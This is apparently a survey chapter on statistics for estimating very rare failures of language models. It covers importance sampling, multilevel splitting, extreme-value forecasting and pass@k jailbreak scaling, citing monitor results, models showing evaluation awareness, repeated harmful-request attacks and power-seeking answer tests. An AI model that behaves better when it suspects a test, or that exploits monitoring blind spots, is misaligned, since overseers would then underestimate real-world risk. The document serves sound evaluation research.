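Another aim of the simulation was to find new kinds of misbehaviour. A limit for one named failure is too low for this purpose, because several unknown kinds could each escape notice. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits for the most common category not yet seen in a sample. Williams and colleagues used a simpler method for the real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their automated search would find any kind that occurred at least ten times.

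To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each kind of failure may have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the detection threshold is then 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 0.0004% for a single named failure. The detection threshold is higher mostly because it requires ten occurrences instead of one.

The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but the threshold assumes that the search catches any misbehaviour that occurs ten times. The evidence for this is limited. In a retrospective test, the search found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, but that is only one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

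OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would not appear in a simulation of one million conversations about 90% of the time.

Outside evaluators can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested it on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce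 in the older conversations.

OpenAI has since made the simulated tools more realistic. A language model now imitates each tool's response, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the relevant code. In a test on coding tasks, a judge trying to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model lacked that access, the figure was 11.6%.

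Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI used this approach on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged no runs from either model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

If the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 such action in 18,000 tasks of this kind. But the monitor had previously flagged this level only in false alarms and artificial tests, so OpenAI had no real cases to measure how many it would miss. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its failure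 rate in real use could be higher than the simulation suggests.

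## Estimating failure probabilities too small to count

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly ten million ordinary runs. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can require far fewer. In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from a different distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results. In multilevel splitting, the evaluator writes the tiny probability as a product of larger ones and estimates each in turn.

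Either method can measure the failure rate over a distribution of prompts, if the prompts are random, or the failure probability for a single prompt, if the prompt is fixed and only the model's outputs are random. That probability may differ greatly from one prompt to another.

### Importance sampling step by step

Let x be a prompt or an output, and let f(x) be its probability in ordinary use. The evaluator chooses a second distribution, the proposal, in which x has probability g(x). The procedure has three steps:

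1. Draw n cases from the proposal.
2. Give each failure the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and give everything else a score of zero.
3. Average the n scores.

A failure that is 1,000 times as common in the proposal as in ordinary use counts as a thousandth of a failure. The expected score of one draw is the sum of g(x) × f(x)/g(x) over all failures. The g(x) cancels, leaving the sum of f(x), which is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failure possible in ordinary use.

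The choice of proposal affects only the variance. Let W be the average weight of the failures that occur in ordinary use. The expected squared score is the sum of g(x)w(x)², which equals the sum of f(x)w(x), or pW. Hence

variance = (pW − p²)/n, and relative error = √((W/p − 1)/n).

In direct counting, the proposal is the original distribution and every weight is 1. In the ideal case for importance sampling, samples from the proposal fail with a much higher probability q, and all failures have the same weight, p/q. The relative error is then √((1/q − 1)/n).

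Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and 10% of draws from the proposal fail, so each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand draws produce about 100 failures and a relative error of 9.5%. Direct counting would need about 11 million runs for the same precision.

A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as in ordinary use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so evaluators try to approximate it.

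### How the weights go wrong

Real weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the average, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy. The weight of an output is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences between two models accumulate. Suppose that the logarithms of these factors vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many draws as with constant weights. After 900 tokens, the standard deviation is 3 and the multiplier is e⁹, or about 8,100. A typical weight is then a ninetieth of the average, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high, as with heavy-tailed harms.

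The variance somewhat overstates the problem because rare, huge errors contribute so much to it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the typical error becomes small at around e^D draws, where D is the average of ln(w(x)/p) over the failures that occur in ordinary use. With constant weights and a proposal that fails 10% of the time, e^D is 10, the number of draws needed to expect one failure. With the uneven weights of the 900-token outputs, e^D is about 900, while the variance formula gives about 81,000. The rule is rough when weights are this uneven, so a careful evaluator would take many more than 900 draws.

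A worse problem arises when the proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose half of the failures in the 1-in-100,000 example are type A and half are type B, and the proposal produces type A 10% of the time but type B only once in 100,000 draws. In 1,000 draws, type B has a 99% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, with a reported relative error of 9.5%. In the other 1% of cases, a single type B failure, with a weight of 0.5, raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. These overestimates keep the method unbiased, but the true relative error is about 500%. If the proposal could never produce type B, the estimate would converge to half the true rate as the number of draws grew.

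Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the exact condition for the estimate to settle on the true value as failures become rarer. A failure picked at random from ordinary use must almost certainly have a weight that is tiny compared with np. In the example, np is 0.01. Type A failures have a weight of 0.00005 and meet the condition, but type B failures have a weight of 0.5 and do not, so the evaluator would need far more than 50,000 draws.

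### What the diagnostics miss

The reported standard error cannot reflect a large weight that has not yet appeared in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a number of draws, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, regardless of how many draws the problem needs.

Other diagnostics measure how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size, defined here as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 100 for 100 equal weights and close to 1 if one weight dominates. Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the largest weight's share of the total, which should on average be below a threshold such as 1%.

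Neither diagnostic can detect a kind of failure missing from the sample. In the example with two types, the evaluator usually sees about 100 type A failures with equal weights, so the effective sample size is about 100 and the largest share is about 1%. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own diagnostic. The original distribution puts just over half of its probability on one of, say, a million values, and the proposal draws every value equally often. Until that one value comes up, every weight is exactly one half, so the weights look perfectly even although they imply a total probability of one half instead of 1.

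An evaluator could catch that error by checking the average weight over all draws, including the successes, which should be 1. This check would not reveal that a rare type of failure is missing. Type B makes up only 5 in a million of the original distribution, so leaving it out hardly changes the average weight.

Defensive mixing limits the weights by taking a share λ of the draws from the original distribution. This keeps g(x) at or above λ·f(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ at one half, the method never needs more than about twice as many draws as direct counting. However, the ordinary draws still turn up rare failures no more often than before. In 1,000 draws, half of them ordinary, type B would still be absent more than 99% of the time.

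### Searching among random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test in which they could check such estimates. They assembled prompts from tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and gave them to three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The models ran at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the prompts. A "failure" occurred when the model produced a particular rare token next.

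To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Even these counts are noisy for the rarest tokens, which occur only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, so direct sampling would almost always have found nothing.

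Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. One raised the probability of prompt tokens that individually made the target more likely. The other altered whole prompts step by step, so it could also exploit combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models. They compared both with extrapolation from the models' internal activations. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. A more refined extrapolation, which splits the activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, did better than the bell curve but worse than importance sampling.

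Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling works only if the search finds real failures. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. No feasible search would find a prompt that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random makes the probability of that hash easy to estimate.

Kim and colleagues searched for failures on their arithmetic problems with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest D within a chosen family. Each of their problem templates has blanks for names and numbers, and the proposal assigns a probability to every possible entry in each blank. The search works as follows:

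1. Make all entries equally likely and draw a batch of problems.
2. Run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. Calculate each entry's share of these failures, using the importance weights.
4. Move the entry's probability a tenth of the way towards that share, then draw a new batch.

After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues applied defensive mixing and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. The method saves runs when failures are concentrated among a few inputs. If every failure involved one of 50 equally likely entries, always using that entry would make failures 50 times as common and cut the number of runs needed about 50-fold. On one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when a number in the problem was 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. For that template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to produce an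 equally narrow 99% interval.

That was by far the largest saving. With the same method settings and the most answers per majority vote, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6, and one combination showed no saving. Voting made a large difference to the saving. It removed most of the randomness in the outputs, so the remaining randomness came mainly from the prompts, and the remaining mistakes were mostly ones the model made consistently. On the template with the 156-fold saving, taking the majority of four answers instead of 16 reduced the saving to a factor of 1.06. Most users ask a question only once, so the smaller figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

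Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each of about 100,000 versions of every template, then resampled the stored answers a billion times to find the true failure rates. The resulting rates are very precise for the stored answers, but not for newly generated ones. The savings are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the best batch sizes, which an evaluator would have to choose in advance.

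### Rare outputs for one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept each prompt fixed and studied the randomness in outputs. They estimated how likely five open-weight models were to give a harmful answer to each request in StrongREJECT. Their proposal distribution was an altered copy of the model that gave harmful answers more often. To keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven, they mixed the two models' token probabilities and used the altered copy for only part of each answer. They chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then used the same proposal for every request.

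Mixing token by token protects less against large weights than mixing whole outputs does. It limits each token's factor to 1/λ, but the limit on an output's weight still grows with every token.

Most estimates from 1,000 proposal outputs per request agreed with the rates among 10,000 ordinary outputs. Angell and colleagues estimated an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. They also tested two models on harmless prompts that might lead the models to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

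The comparison treated the failure rates measured in the 10,000 ordinary outputs as the true probabilities, but these rates are unreliable for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs once on average in that many outputs, and the comparison leaves out requests with no observed failures. The remaining requests with this true probability have an average measured rate of about 1.6 in 10,000. A request with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is included only if it fails at least once, which makes its measured rate at least ten times too high.

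Some of the estimates are far smaller, down to about 5 in a trillion, and nobody could check these by direct sampling. They may be right, but if the altered copy's harmful answers differ from those the original model would occasionally give, all the observed weights will be tiny and the estimate will be much too low.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the grader's errors remain in the result.

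### Multilevel splitting

For multilevel splitting, the evaluator needs a score that shows how close a case is to failure. If the failure is an answer that runs past 20,000 tokens, the score can be the answer's length. With five levels, the failure rate is

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given level 4).

If each of the five factors is 0.1, p is 1 in 100,000. The evaluator draws 1,000 cases, sets level 1 at the lowest score among the top 100, and replaces the other 900 with altered copies of the top 100. A random acceptance rule keeps the copies consistent with the original distribution, and the evaluator rejects any change that lowers a score below level 1. The new set of 1,000 then represents ordinary cases above level 1, and its top 100 define level 2. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) credits this scheme to Au and Beck, who named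 it subset simulation, and to Cérou and Guyader.

Ideally, the 1,000 cases at each level are independent, and each factor then has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Relative variances of independent factors approximately add up when they are small, so five levels give 0.045, a relative error of about 21%. Each further tenfold decrease in p adds one level, so the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p, as *SCARCE* (2026) notes.

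| Failure rate | Levels | Cases in total | Relative error | Direct runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 21% | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 | 7,000 | 25% | 160 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 9,000 | 28% | 12 billion |

Real samples give less precise estimates than this because altered copies resemble their originals. Suppose the 1,000 cases at each level after the first form 100 families of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The design effect at those levels is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the relative error for five levels rises from 21% to about 45%. Similarities that persist across levels would raise the error further.

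Splitting can also miss a whole region of failures. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) point out in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when failures lie in several separate regions, the altered copies can become trapped near one of them. The evaluator may then get a plausible estimate that covers only some of the failures, as with a poor proposal in importance sampling. If the precursors of one kind of failure have ordinary scores, the evaluator will usually discard them at the first level.

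Dorman and colleagues' experiment on hard-to-read children's stories shows how slowly such moves can work, although it combined importance sampling with altered copies instead of using levels. The prompt was fixed and the outputs were random. At each step, they cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured extreme text. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct completions, they reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. But doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by almost as much as the estimates themselves. Direct completions could not be used to check these estimates, because they contained few or no stories that extreme.

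### Splitting on language models

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried splitting in Wu and Hilton's setting, with random prompts, deterministic models and the same true probabilities. They altered the model's internal activations rather than its prompts, and used the target token's lead over the most likely other token as the score. To judge which alterations were plausible, they fitted a distribution to real activations. Any error in the tail of that distribution carries over to the estimates, and such errors caused some severe underestimates.

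The best method depended on how heavily the error measure penalised underestimates. Wu and Hilton measure error as r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate gives an error of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. The refined extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it beat splitting on this measure. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the extrapolation on the two-layer model.

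Importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when the estimate is zero. They avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero, so it doesn't need this adjustment. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure, while one ranking models needs the method with the smaller typical error.

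Splitting can also work on partly written outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and start many answers at once, each with an equal weight. At set points, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, and give each group the same number of continuations. For example, if 2 of 100 answers seem more likely to fail, 50 continuations share their total weight of 0.02, at 0.0004 each. The other 98 answers are also replaced by 50 continuations, with a weight of 0.0196 each. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

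This estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and a poor grouping only increases its variance. The original model generates every continuation, so the method doesn't need a proposal model or a rule for accepting altered copies. The evaluator can also reuse the same answers if the definition of failure changes.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to prompts, for use on models that evaluators can reach only through a company's servers. A list of 200 random numbers determines a prompt of 40 tokens, and small changes to the numbers give related prompts. They looked for extremely long answers and endless repetition. They ran the ten open-weight models without random sampling, so only the prompts were random. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the providers' default settings, which add randomness to the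 outputs.

Each level had a probability of 0.1 and used 1,000 cases, of which 900 were new after the first level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 3,700 runs gave an estimated probability of 0.034% that an answer would be at least 20,000 tokens long. In the ideal case, that estimate would have a relative error of 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match it. The method lost its advantage over direct sampling when the behaviour was common. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so Eshra and colleagues counted how often it occurred instead.

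In each of the four set-ups used to check the method, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper does not claim that the method is accurate for probabilities lower than those checked.

The estimates also depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues use a second model's vocabulary to turn the random numbers into text, and replacing that model changed some failure rates by a factor of up to about 100. The results are therefore useful for comparing models on identical prompts, but they do not indicate how often users will encounter the behaviour.

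## From test results to failures at deployment scale

Two models with the same average failure rate can pose very different risks when users can send a prompt more than once. Suppose both fail in 1% of runs. In model A, every prompt has a 1% chance of failing each time. In model B, 1% of prompts always fail and the others never do. If users send every prompt 100 times, about 63% of prompts will fail at least once in model A, but only 1% in model B.

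### The chance of at least one failure

If N queries fail independently with probabilities p_1 to p_N, the chance that none fails is the product of the factors 1 − p_i. Hence

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

When each query's failure probability p_i is small, the Poisson approximation for the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−S), where S is the expected number of failures. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, so the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

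If every query is a new prompt drawn at random, only the average failure rate p matters, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N for both model A and model B. The two models differ when the same prompt is repeated, because an attacker retries it or many users ask the same thing. After K runs on each prompt, the expected share of prompts with at least one failure is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K. The table gives this share for three models that all fail in 1% of runs.

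| Runs per prompt (K) | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Uneven risk | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 1% |

In the "uneven risk" column, the p_i follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. About half of the prompts have a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, and about 2% fail more than a tenth of the time. Past the first hundred runs, each tenfold increase in K produces a first failure in only about a fifth of the prompts that have not yet failed.

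Real jailbreak attempts follow a similar pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attacks on several models with 159 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If each attack with prompt i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that all K attacks fail is (1 − p_i)^K, which shrinks exponentially as K grows. But averaged over all prompts, the share that had resisted every attack usually shrank only as a power of K. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough prompts have a p_i very close to zero. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no prompts were resistant enough to slow the decline.

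An evaluator can use this connection to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each prompt, then average 1 − (1 − p_i)^K over that distribution. They checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per prompt. When limited to 10,000 attempts across the whole set, their method was much more accurate than extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. They also recommend using most of the attempts on the prompts that succeed least often, because these determine the result at large K. The method assumes that p_i stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

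### How unevenly models fail

Angell and colleagues measured how many of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, sent without any jailbreak, eventually get a harmful answer. They first sampled one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
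| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. A developer choosing between them would need to know how many times an attacker can retry.

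The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in every 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes such mistakes less often. If it errs equally often on every model and request, its false alarm rate is at most about 1 in 50,000, and false alarms account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

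Small changes in wording can greatly change p_i. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of almost every request, then estimated the failure probabilities by importance sampling. The rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but separate sampling confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

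Many prompts also lie near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label in the 20 runs. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, the range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

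Some of these changes are differences of degree or errors by the judge. The average share of unstable prompts falls from 25% to 11% if partial help is counted as refusal, and to 18% if it is counted as compliance. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to the answers for 9 of them. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable kind, so the overall figures overstate how often the models' responses to dangerous requests varied.

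For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95.1%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples are reasonable for finding a model's usual response but far too few for measuring the risk from retries. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 20 runs has "refusal" as its majority label, yet an attacker who sends it 100 times will get at least one harmful answer more than 99% of the time.

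### Forecasting the worst prompt

An evaluation may cover a thousand prompts, while a deployed model may receive billions, including some far more likely to cause a failure than any the evaluator tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how risky those prompts will be. It works even if the evaluation produced no failures, because it uses each prompt's failure probability instead of a pass or fail. The method has four steps:

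1. Draw n prompts from the distribution expected in deployment and estimate the failure probability p_i of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p_i).
3. Rank the prompts by score. The highest score stands for the level that about 1 prompt in n exceeds, the second highest for the level that 2 in n exceed, and so on. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
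4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N to find the score that about one deployment prompt in N will exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose that the highest failure probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so ten times as many prompts reduced −ln p by a third. A straight line in the scores means that every further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again:

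| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The last three rows are forecasts. This example draws the line through two points, but the real method fits it to ten. In an evaluation with 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest score estimates the highest score among 100 prompts.

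Jones and colleagues also use the same fitted line to forecast the chance of at least one failure in N queries. They draw N failure probabilities at random, taking common values from the evaluation and rarer ones from the line, and put them into the formula for that chance. The result can be high even if no single prompt is likely to fail.

### Why a straight line?

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Very roughly, the Fréchet family arises from heavy tails, the Weibull family from tails that end at a fixed limit, and the Gumbel family from many of the tails in between.

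For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). For large x, this is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. Jones and colleagues therefore call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

They had no proof that failure scores belong to the Gumbel family. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's error on new text falls as a power of the amount of computation. Searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. Even if the scores do belong to the family, that would not guarantee a straight line at the sizes evaluators use. For example, the normal distribution belongs to the family, but the logarithm of its tail is curved.

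Other fields often let the data determine the tail's curvature. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold. Under this distribution, a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y with probability (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, this probability becomes e^(−y/σ), whose logarithm is the straight line used in the Gumbel-tail method. Estimating ξ from ten points would be very imprecise, so fixing it at zero makes the forecast steadier but introduces an error if the tail is curved.

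### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each chemical or hazard. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which is the model before it was trained to act as an assistant.

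For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, a method they call log-normal. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

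The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest failure probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is an advantage for safety work. Still, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

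In most of these tests, "failure" meant that the model produced one specific sentence containing a harmful fact. Evaluators can calculate the probability of that sentence from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but the calculation leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. In a smaller test that came closer to measuring actual harm, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest value in the evaluation would not change. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the evaluation to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

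The researchers also wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. For questions where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

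The forecasts were less successful in a practical application. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Better probabilities for each prompt

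Sampling every prompt thousands of times is expensive, which is why Jones and colleagues relied so much on single sentences. Importance sampling can lower the cost, and Angell and colleagues used it to predict risk on new prompts from a judge's verdicts on whole answers. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of N new prompts exceeds t is

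1 − F(t)^N.

They took F directly from the evaluation prompts and found that the predictions closely matched the results on the deployment prompts.

This is an easier task than forecasting for a real deployment, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and nearly every request had rewordings in both. Without a fitted tail, the formula also assigns zero probability to any prompt riskier than the worst one in the evaluation. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the Gumbel-tail method, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same for estimates from multilevel splitting, but neither team tested the combination.

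### Where the forecast breaks down

Because the line depends on ten scores, small chance differences in the highest scores can change the forecast considerably. In the worked example, if the highest probability among 1,000 prompts had been 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 6% instead of 1.7%. If it had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast would have been 0.3%. Using ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but the highest score still influences the slope most.

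The published forecasts are single numbers without error bars. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) argues that forecasts of extremes should be probability distributions, which would show a developer how much worse than expected the worst prompt might be. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, far short of billions of queries, and used Claude models from 2024 that have long been superseded.

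*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the method on eleven newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the results were less encouraging. The prompts were 85,601 real user messages labelled toxic in the WildChat dataset, and a reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 evaluation prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability of failure was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

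These figures show the method at a disadvantage, because 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest evaluation Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from each model's worst case. But the direction of the error is worrying, because Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain both results by splitting the forecast error into three parts. One is random noise from the ranking. The method assigns the highest of n scores a share of about 1/n, but the logarithm of its true share is lower on average, so the fitted line tends to predict too much risk. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw so few underestimates. Another part comes from curvature, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

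The last part arises when the evaluation contains no prompts of the most dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model instructed to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. Without any attacks in the sample, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50, and fitting a more flexible curve would not have helped.

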